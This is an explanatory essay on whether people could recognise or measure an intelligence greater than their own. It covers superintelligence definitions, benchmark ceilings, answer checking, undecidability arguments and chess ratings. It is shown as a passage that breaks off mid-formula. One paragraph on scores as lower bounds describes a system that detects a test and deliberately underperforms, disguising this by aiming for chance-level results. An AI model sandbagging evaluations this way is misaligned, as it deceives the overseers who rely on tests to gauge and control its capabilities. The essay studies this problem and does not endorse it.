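# Can People Recognise an Intelligence Greater Than Their Own, and What Tests Could Show It?

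## What it means for a system to surpass human intelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

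The wording that most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote both definitions in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* before attacking the picture of intelligence behind them. The definitions are similar, but Good's requires a machine to outperform the cleverest individual at everything. Bostrom's requires a wide margin but allows a few weak spots, and its comparison is with "humans", which could mean one person or all of them.

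Neither definition includes a test. People would have to write the test and grade the answers, and some argue that a mind cannot judge another mind above its own level. Even if that argument is wrong, people need to define "above" clearly before they can test for it.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, compares the ways a mind can improve to the ways a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

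A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Suppose an exact software copy of a competent lawyer's mind ran a thousand times as fast as the original brain. A good lawyer could do any of its work, but the copy would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as a million human-level programs that divide a research project among themselves. Adding members or organising them better improves it. Companies and academic fields are modest existing examples. The guide presents this form more as a route to the other two than as a separate kind of intelligence, since the purpose of having many members is to get faster or better results.

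A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, though it need not be faster than people at other work. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would not discover algebra even with more time and more members. A quality superintelligence might find ideas that are as far beyond us as algebra is beyond chimpanzees.

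A commenter in the online discussion of the chapter, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, wondered whether a difference in quality is only a difference in speed. A person can carry out any computable procedure by hand, one step at a time, so perhaps the machine just finishes sooner. That is true of a person with unlimited time and paper, but Bostrom's definition concerns what people can do in practice, which excludes a calculation that takes ten thousand lifetimes. Someone would also have to find the procedure, which is usually the hard part.

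A system that answers in a minute a question that would take an expert a week has shown that it thinks faster than the expert. To show that it also thinks better, it has to succeed at work that experts fail at however long they try.

### Which humans?

The human baseline is whoever the system is compared with: an average person, an expert, the best individual, or humanity working together. Bostrom describes machine progress using several such levels. In a passage quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, a machine first matches the human baseline and later the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom uses "strong superintelligence" only for a level far beyond that. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the following chapter, adds a point Bostrom calls "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

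The distance between those marks can be very large. A system might do every task of an aircraft engineer better than any living engineer, and ten times as fast. It would be superhuman compared with the best engineer, but not compared with a manufacturer that has five thousand engineers. The manufacturer would still finish designing an airliner long before the system, because that job splits into thousands of parts that people can work on at once.

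A different kind of task can reverse the ranking again. A person thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, as *Superintelligence 5* observes, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Large organisations are also slow. A shop responds to a thief no faster than the employee who happens to be standing there, even if the company spent months working out good procedures. So our imaginary system might lose to the manufacturer on the airliner and beat it at spotting the flaw in a single argument.

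Software complicates the comparison further because its owner can copy it. A thousand copies might overtake the manufacturer on the airliner too. Anyone who claims that "the system" surpasses humans therefore needs to specify how many copies were running, for how long, and which humans they faced.

### Rankings, fixed standards and ceilings

The order of finish in a race is a relative measurement that ranks the runners against one another. Their times are absolute measurements, made against a fixed standard, and only the times show how far ahead the winner was.

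Test scores often show which system is better without showing how capable either one is. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but the questions may have been so easy that neither is any good. He would rather measure the capability behind the score. For a system that solves mazes, that could be the largest maze it can reliably solve, which should stay the same even if the test uses easier mazes. This approach requires the tester to understand what makes a maze hard, and nobody has that kind of understanding for "intelligence" in general.

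Burden also notes that two systems that both score 99% may differ in ability if the test distinguishes poorly between high scorers. This is called the ceiling effect.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, went from one end of its range to the other within a year. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and comes with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the test, bases the score on the number of actions a player takes. Thinking is free, which removes raw speed from the comparison. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system needs *a* actions, the level score is

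min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels carry more weight than early ones, and no game can contribute more than 100%. The cap on *h*/*a* prevents a lucky exploit on one level from outweighing the rest.

Under this formula, a system that needs twice the human number of actions on every level scores 25% for the whole game. A system that needs exactly the human number scores 100%, as does one that needs half or a tenth as many. Capping the score at human parity suits the foundation's purpose, which is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, but it means the score can't measure performance above the human level.

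In March 2026 the gap covered nearly the whole scoring range. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%. Results that low are about as hard to interpret as results near the top. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous version of the test, warned that scores below 5% on that version probably came from noise. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it at the time.

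By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports the raw action counts, which are more revealing than the scores. At its highest effort setting, the model scored 98.6% and used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A system that only matched the baseline on every level would have scored higher.

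Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, in November 2026. According to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, while a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 98.2% and 54.9%. The gap between the two models is 1.8 points on the adapted setup, where both are near the ceiling, and 15.4 points on the standard one, where both are well below it. The change of setup may account for some of that difference, but a ceiling also narrows the gap between scores.

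The setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories. OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over this when the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI maintained that a benchmark always measures the surrounding technology along with the model, and ARC Prize answered that a uniform setup keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. People remember earlier moves as they play, so the adapted setup is arguably better for comparing models with humans, and the standard one for comparing companies.

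The ARC Prize Foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them finished it. This is what it means to say that humans can solve "100%" of the games. The human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it. Beating that figure is weak evidence that a system could beat the best human puzzle-solver, and no evidence that it could beat a team. The foundation does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

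Models are also scoring at or near the maximum on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. In *GPT-6 Astra: Too Good*, the blogger Alberto Romero compares asking how good such models are to judging a chess engine by whether it can beat the champion Magnus Carlsen, when all of them can. Measuring how far a system surpasses people requires a scale that extends beyond human performance.

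### Does intelligence lie on one scale?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks there is no such scale to extend. The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, makes five objections to the expectation of superhuman AI:

- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
- People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI systems will not have them either.
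- Cost will limit how closely anyone can reproduce human thought in another material.
- No dimension of intelligence extends without limit.
- Intelligence is only one factor in progress, which also needs experiments and data.

The objection about cost has little bearing on measurement, since a system could surpass people without thinking as they do. The objection about progress matters mainly for tests based on a system's inventions. The objection about limits is weak, because a limit could lie far above us. Kelly asks why humans might not already be at the maximum but gives no evidence that they are. Even a mind that thought no better than a human could think faster, and a faster human-like mind is the first item on his own list of minds superior to ours in some way.

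Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions is stronger. A parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus are hard to rank by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it is very bad at most of what people do. Kelly expects AI to be similarly uneven, because engineers always trade one strength against another. He argues that machines together outdo the human body at every physical feat, yet no single machine beats an average person at all of them. He predicts that no single AI will do everything better than we do.

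Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weigh them, so two equally plausible models of general intelligence might give the same system quite different scores. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes in the same domain. An image classifier may correctly label a huge range of pictures but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such errors don't necessarily show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it.

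If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a very high IQ score settles whether a system has great ability, and testers should be slow to generalise from either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, offers some evidence for their view. It describes a study in which 316 people attempted 400 puzzles from the first version of the tests, and the puzzles that people found hard were not reliably the ones that AI systems found hard. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accuses enthusiasts of committing the fallacy of composition by inferring excellence at everything from excellence at some mathematics.

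"Smarter than humans" can still be a meaningful phrase. Suppose system A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in conversation, while a person scores 5 and 6. Which is more intelligent depends on how the two scores are weighted, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the choice of weights is arbitrary. But if system B scores 9 and 8, it beats the person under any weights. A system that is better in every domain is superior even without a single scale, and Bostrom's definition comes close to requiring this. Kelly's prediction that no one machine will do everything better also depends on the idea being meaningful. The disagreement is then about whether anyone will build such a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of superhuman strengths and subhuman gaps is much more likely.

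The reply gives a ranking but not the size of the gap. B leads by four points in mathematics and two in conversation, but its overall margin can't be calculated without weights. Bostrom also wrote "virtually all", so someone has to decide which failures are small enough to ignore. If a system outdoes people in 97 of 100 domains, whether it surpasses human intelligence depends largely on what the other three are and who drew up the list. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what its user wanted. Most people would put working out what a user wants on the list, and an ordinary human assistant can do it.

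## The argument that people cannot judge a mind above their own level

Even if everyone agreed on which domains to test, people would still have to run the tests. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), Huyen compares this to a student marking the teacher's work. Most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao compared it to a mediocre graduate student. People joked that if assessing o1 already took one of the best mathematicians alive, nobody would be left to assess the next models.

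Taken to its end, this worry becomes an argument that nobody could ever recognise a superintelligence. The examiner is whoever sets the questions, supplies the right answers or grades the responses, and the argument covers all three jobs:

1. To show that a system is more intelligent than people, an examiner has to ask it questions hard enough to separate it from the most able people.
2. The examiner has to know the right answers.
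3. The examiner has to grade what the system says, including answers that nobody expected.
4. Each of these jobs takes at least as much ability as the system has.
5. No person or group of people has as much ability as a superintelligence.
6. So no human examiner can show that a system is superintelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 5 is close to true by definition. Premise 4 is the doubtful one, because it holds for only some kinds of question.

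### Setting, answering and grading

Asking a hard question takes little ability. A child can ask how to cure cancer, and mathematicians have posed many problems that they could not solve. Finding questions that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones is harder, though setting a wide range of difficulties helps, as with Burden's mazes. But no test would include an ability that nobody had imagined, so people would underrate a system that had one.

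An examiner can also know an answer without being able to work it out, by starting from the answer and building the question around it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, report that a chimpanzee called Ayumu, tested this way, could note where the digits 1 to 9 were on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, when many people struggle to place even one. The experimenters could mark his answers without having a memory like his because they had a record of where the digits had been. Sometimes the answer becomes known later, as with a weather forecast.

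Another problem arises when the ground truth, the answer that the grader treats as correct, is only an expert's opinion. Suppose experts write the answer key for 100 questions and get four of them wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 96, while one that gives the same answers as the experts, including the four wrong ones, scores 100. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may just mean that a system agrees with the experts more often.

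Premise 4 is most convincing when applied to grading. Anyone can tell that a book summary is bad if it is gibberish, as Huyen points out, but the grader may have to read the book to judge a coherent one. A legal strategy or a plan for reducing unemployment is even harder to grade, because there is no book to compare it with. A grader who can't follow the reasoning can't tell an excellent answer from a plausible bad one.

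### Detecting superiority, measuring it and understanding it

People who say we could not judge a superior mind may mean any of three different things: that we couldn't tell it was superior, that we couldn't tell by how much, or that we couldn't understand how it works. A beginner who loses twenty games of chess in a row to a stranger knows the stranger is better, but she can't tell whether he is a good club player or the world champion, and she has no idea how he chooses his moves.

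Dogs are in a similar position with their owners. A dog learns that people can open gates and tins, and goes to a person when it wants one opened. This is a crude way to detect a superior ability, and the dog presumably can't tell a great mathematician from someone who is bad at sums. It will also never understand how the tin got into the house.

Detection can also fail if the test suits the examiner and not the candidate. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test designed for people. The dog scores zero because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. If dogs set the tests, people would have to follow scent trails, and the dogs might reasonably conclude that people are unintelligent.

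Ants are even less able than dogs to judge people. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, the people enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed anteaters on farms to kill more of them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. In another story, people can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease. Even those ants could learn that the directions were good, though they would be relying on a superior source without understanding it.

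Conitzer admits that the analogy fails in places. Ants did not create people, for instance, whereas people are creating AI. People can also copy an AI system, restart it and ask it the same question a thousand times. For measurement, though, it matters more that ants and dogs have no writing, arithmetic, instruments or exams. People can check a long argument one step at a time, over years, and share the work with thousands of others.

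These advantages help people detect superior intelligence and sometimes measure it, but they help less with understanding it. A person can check every line of a calculation and still not see why it works, and a superintelligence might have ideas that human concepts capture as poorly as an ant's concepts capture a farm.

### How well people judge those who are more able

Psychologists have studied whether less able people make worse judges of others, though nobody can experiment with a gap as large as the one between ants and people. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell students a grammar test, and some weeks later invited back those who had scored in the top and bottom quarters. Each graded five other students' tests. The correlation between their grades and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones, where 1 is perfect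 agreement and 0 is none.

After seeing other students' tests, the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank, because the others had done worse than they had assumed. The weak students did not lower their estimates, even after reading work better than their own.

So the less able were worse graders, as premise 4 would suggest. But 0.37 is well above 0, so they could tell good work from bad to some extent. Critics have attacked the more famous finding from the same research, that unskilled people greatly overrate themselves. Scientific American explains that students in the bottom quarter beat only about 12% of their peers on average, so a wrong guess about their own rank will nearly always be too high. That criticism doesn't apply to the grades the students gave other people.

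Intelligence in general is harder to judge than grammar. For *The good judge of intelligence*, the psychologist Christoph Heine and colleagues showed 198 people one-minute videos of 50 others reading a weather report and explaining what symmetry is. The people in the videos had also taken intelligence tests. More intelligent judges were more accurate, but none of the judges' traits had a correlation with accuracy above 0.23, so intelligence accounted for at most about 5% of the differences in accuracy.

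Knowing someone doesn't seem to make people very accurate judges of that person's intelligence. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites research in which acquaintances' ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with measured intelligence, while people's ratings of themselves had a correlation of only 0.32.

None of this research isolates how people judge someone far more able than themselves, and everyone involved was within the human range of intelligence. It does suggest that personal impressions are a poor way to measure intelligence, whoever is judging.

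### Checking an answer without being able to find it

Many answers are far easier to check than to find, a difference known as verification asymmetry. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. If she tries the primes in order, 22 will fail before she reaches 83. But if somebody tells her the answer is 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, a hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the solution takes 27 quick looks, one for each row, column and box.

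The difference grows with the size of the problem. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product is so hard that people use such numbers to keep messages secret.

The checker doesn't even have to know the best possible answer. Suppose a company's planners want a short delivery route through 1,000 towns, and the best they can find is 21,000 kilometres long. A system then finds one of 20,000 kilometres. Anyone with a table of distances can add up the stages and confirm that the system's route is 1,000 kilometres shorter, although nobody knows the shortest possible route. That difference measures how much better the system did, but it can't be converted into a difference in intelligence.

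Programmers routinely rely on this kind of check. In one of Huyen's examples, a programmer tests a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by checking whether it returns 5 for 15 and 20. A program that always returned 5 would pass, so testers use many cases, but some inputs remain untested. In mathematics, a checker can go through every step of a proof, which makes machine-found proofs unusually good evidence.

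Premise 4 therefore fails wherever there is a quick check, but much important work doesn't have one. For example, adding up the stages of a route gives its length but doesn't show that no shorter route exists. Huyen also notes that it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge a single move.

### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To describe exactly what a much cleverer character would do, the author would have to be that clever.

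People can still have reasonable expectations about such a character. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same moves for both. Her belief that Kasparov is better affects only who she expects to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can predict that they will reach the airport without knowing which turns their friend will take on the way.

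A commenter objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably and ends up in the hole, yet nobody thinks gravity is highly intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will finish, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict how the game will end.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose a person gives odds on each move that Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those odds. The person has the same expectations about either player's next move, but should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that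 the person had missed.

Yudkowsky's name for the property that Deep Blue has here is efficiency. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to certain people, in some domain, if it makes no errors that they can systematically predict. This applies to its estimates and to its actions. The agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but people can't say in advance that it will guess 10% too high. And its plan does at least as well, by the agent's own goals, as any plan that they can suggest. If the agent chooses plan π₀, then for every plan π₁ that people can think of,

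E[*U* | π₀] ≥ E[*U* | π₁]

where *U* measures how well the outcome meets the agent's goals and E is the average to expect. Stock prices are a familiar example of efficient estimates: they are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. For an ordinary player, a modern chess program is an example of efficient action.

People can use efficiency to recognise superiority without understanding it. If they repeatedly try to improve on the system's plans and their own turn out worse, they have good reason to trust its next plan over their own. But failed attempts cannot prove that the system is efficient, however many there are, because a single better plan from a person would show that it is not.

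This comparison also can't measure the size of a lead. Kasparov and the lesser grandmaster are both efficient relative to a beginner, who can't improve on the moves of either. The comparison can't separate players who are both above the level of whoever is looking for the better move. Some tasks also have a low ceiling on performance. Arbital's *Superintelligent* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against it.

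The observer also has to know what the system is trying to do, since a brilliant player who wanted to lose would look like a terrible one. Observers can also be too charitable. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* advises anyone who sees a strong chess engine make an odd move to conclude that it has found something good. That is sensible when the engine has won thousands of games, but with a system that has no such record, an observer who followed the same advice would treat every mistake as evidence of intelligence.

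Finally, a system can be superior without being efficient. Arbital concedes that even chess programs far better than any human made some moves that a human could improve on. The "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect might outdo people at nearly everything but make silly errors that keep it from being efficient.

### Tools and other judges

Examiners also have help. Specialists can divide a long answer among themselves, and a computer can run any code or do any sums it contains. AI models can grade answers too, though people then need a reason to trust the grader. Premise 4 should therefore compare the system with the examiners and all their tools.

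*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) offers a mathematical account of how much the examiner matters. It starts from the idea that randomness depends on the observer. A coin toss is random enough for someone who calls heads or tails by eye, but not for someone with sensors that measure the throw and a computer that predicts how the coin will land. Murty and colleagues think that intelligence depends on the observer in the same way.

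In their framework, a capability μ is a source of acceptable answers. An evaluator *e* puts a series of questions to either the model *g* or the capability μ, without knowing which, and can use earlier replies to choose later questions. It then accepts or rejects what it has been talking to. Its power to tell the two apart is

|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts μ]|

Suppose an evaluator accepts the genuine capability 95% of the time and the model 90% of the time. The difference is 0.05, so the model looks nearly as good as the real thing. An evaluator with better questions might accept the model only 60% of the time, which raises the difference to 0.35 for the same model.

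Murty and colleagues call a way of training models "pseudointelligent" if, with high probability, the evaluator can't distinguish the resulting models from the capabilities they have learned. The evaluator also learns from examples of each capability, which must be separate from the model's examples. Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who put more resources into models should also put more into evaluators, but they leave how much more to future work.

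This states the examiner's problem precisely, but it doesn't prove premise 4. The definitions don't require the evaluator to be as powerful as the model, but they do require a supply of acceptable answers, which people may lack for questions beyond their own ability. The formula also doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. If μ stands for the answers of human experts, an evaluator might tell the model apart from them for either reason.

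### What the undecidability theorem proves

Another argument for pessimism comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) warn that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", although their main theorem is about harm rather than recognising superintelligence.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a procedure that could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They take any program *T* and build a new one that runs *T* and, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when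 *T* stops. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

The warning about superintelligence is based on Rice's theorem. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues treat displaying superintelligence as a property of this kind.

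Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a verdict on a particular one. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops obviously halts, despite Turing's and Church's undecidability results.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention a harder case, "busy beavers", which are the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. By 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, had settled all of them.

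Fox also doubts that Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. He argues that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even if the answers were just as good. Intelligence would then depend on how a program works as well as on its outputs, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties. Some of them, such as the number of states a machine has, are easy to decide, while others are undecidable.

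Fox only conjectures that intelligence requires a time limit, and someone who cares about the quality of thought and not its speed could reject the conjecture. Fox concludes that nobody has proved machine intelligence to be either decidable or undecidable.

An ordinary test could be useful either way, because it only has to provide evidence. A driving test, for example, is useful even though it doesn't prove that a driver will never crash.

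### Why a score is a lower bound

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider how to test an agent when the tester may not know what it can perceive, how fast it works or what it wants. The way the tester presents a task can make an enormous difference. They mention Kate Allatt, whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Their ideal test therefore takes the best result over all the possible set-ups:

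*U*(π, *M*, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of lim(τ→∞) Υ(π, *M*, θ, τ)

Here Υ is the score that agent π gets on the tasks *M* in time τ, using set-up θ, and Θ contains all the set-ups. With infinitely many set-ups, the tester can never try them all, and the next one might always give a higher score. Further testing can raise the estimate towards the true value, but the tester never knows whether the estimate has reached it. This is why Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the evaluation of intelligence "at most, semi-computable". The evaluation becomes computable if the tester limits the set-ups and the agents.

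They agree that a more intelligent examiner might test more effectively, which partly supports premise 4. But they worry that such an examiner might be unfair or might not follow a clear procedure, and they prefer a standard test that adapts to the candidate.

Scores can also overstate ability. A system may have seen the questions before, and a very long test may teach the skill it is meant to measure. A good score may also mean little outside the test. In 2003 Dowe and a colleague wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests without being intelligent in any broader sense. Barring luck and cheating, a score shows the least that a system can do on that kind of task.

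A system that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform. A student who wants to avoid the advanced class can easily fail an exam she could have passed, but would find it harder to pass one that is beyond her. An examiner can detect clumsy attempts to fail. On 100 questions with four options each, a candidate who guesses will get about 25 right. One who gets only 2 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful candidate would aim for 25 and get the same score as one who knew nothing.

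## Chess and Go: superiority shown by winning

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, whether or not spectators understand the winner's moves. These games were therefore among the first demanding intellectual activities in which people agreed that machines had become better than any living person.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In the 1970s chess programs won amateur tournaments but were far weaker than grandmasters, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess computer. Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, and lost the six-game match 4–2. IBM then improved the machine and hired more grandmasters to advise the team. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

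Kasparov's 1997 rematch with Deep Blue was a landmark, but six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each will still win a six-game match about 39% of the time. Someone who knew only the score could not have ruled out that Kasparov was as strong as Deep Blue, or stronger.

The result also gives little indication of how much of Deep Blue's advantage was speed. The machine evaluated 200 million positions per second, so a person who looked at one position every second would need more than six years to get through one second of its work. Anyone can understand the method, but no realistic amount of extra thinking time would make up for the difference in speed.

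Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. He runs DeepMind and has an interest in telling the story that way, and a win doesn't prove that every move in it was good. Still, the win gave the commentators a reason to reconsider a move they might have gone on calling a mistake if AlphaGo had lost.

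Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities until one of its moves changed his mind. But an unusual move does not by itself show superiority. DeepMind estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37. The Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game, his only win against AlphaGo.

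In the fifth game, AlphaGo made another early move that looked like a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes how commentators went back and forth about who was ahead until Lee resigned after 280 moves. The result was clear even to people who had been unable to tell who was ahead during the game.

### Manheim's thought experiment

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim asks what would have happened if people had relied on expert opinion instead of results. The example is set in 1970, when the best chess programs, such as Mac Hack VI, play decently but are no match for grandmasters. To track the programs' progress, a tester asks grandmasters to grade their moves, or checks how often a program finds the move that a grandmaster thinks best.

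Manheim thinks having grandmasters grade the programs' moves would have worked for decades. When a program and a grandmaster disagreed in 1970, the program was nearly always wrong, so the grades would have put the programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred did not always win. A decade later every serious engine was better than the best people, and the grades would not have shown which engine was stronger.

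The grandmasters' opinions would have been a flawed answer key. If they picked the best move in 85 of 100 test positions, a perfect program would score only 85. A program that copied their choices in 85 positions, mistakes included, and blundered in the other 15 would get the same score.

Grandmasters can learn, and they may change their grade for a move they rejected once they see how it goes on to win, much as the commentators did with move 37. But they are then basing the grade on the result of the game.

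Manheim points out that a grandmaster couldn't necessarily tell a slightly better program from a vastly better one by playing against them. He says chess programs did not become wildly better than the best people until about ten years after Deep Blue, and that people know this because the programs played one another.

Computers now grade human chess players. The *Changelog* of Lichess, a free chess website, records that in July 2026 its computer analysis began to show players their accuracy in the opening, middlegame and endgame separately.

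### How the Elo rating works

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most of chess uses. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With equal ratings, the expected score *E* is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but the expected score rises by less each time because it cannot exceed 1.

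After each game a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* is a fixed multiplier, 10 for top players. So a strong player gains almost nothing by beating a weak one. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used to gain 0.8 points for each win over opponents rated more than 400 points below him, until FIDE, the international chess federation, changed its rules. He then scored 5.5 out of 6 at a festival in Canada and lost 3.4 rating points, as Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025) reported. He lost more points from his one draw than he gained from his five wins, and the net loss implies an expected score of about 5.84.

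The formula also shows why a player who always loses can't tell from her results which opponent is stronger. Suppose an amateur rated 1600 plays one engine rated 2400 and another rated 2800. She can expect about 1 point in 100 games against the first and 1 in 1,000 against the second. Leaving draws aside, her chance of losing twenty games in a row is 82% against the weaker engine and 98% against the stronger one, so she will most likely lose every game to both. But if the engines play each other, the stronger one should score about 91%, and twenty games will almost certainly show which is stronger.

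To get a rating gap from a score, the formula can be turned round:

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*))

If the winner has taken every game, *E* is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Twenty straight losses are good evidence that the gap is more than about 320 points, since a smaller gap would produce them less than 5% of the time. They put no upper limit on the gap, because the ceiling effect applies here too and an even stronger player would also have won all twenty games.

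Two players can be compared through a chain of opponents without ever meeting. If A has odds of ten to one against B, B has the same odds against C, and C has them against D, then A is rated 1,200 points above D. No people had to take part when AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess and beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised programs, which was already far better than any person.

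### The Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians know Elo's formula in another form. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for any set of comparisons between pairs. Each competitor has a positive strength *s*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

*P* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Now let *s* = 10^(*R*/400), where *R* is the competitor's Elo rating, and divide the top and bottom by *s*ᵢ:

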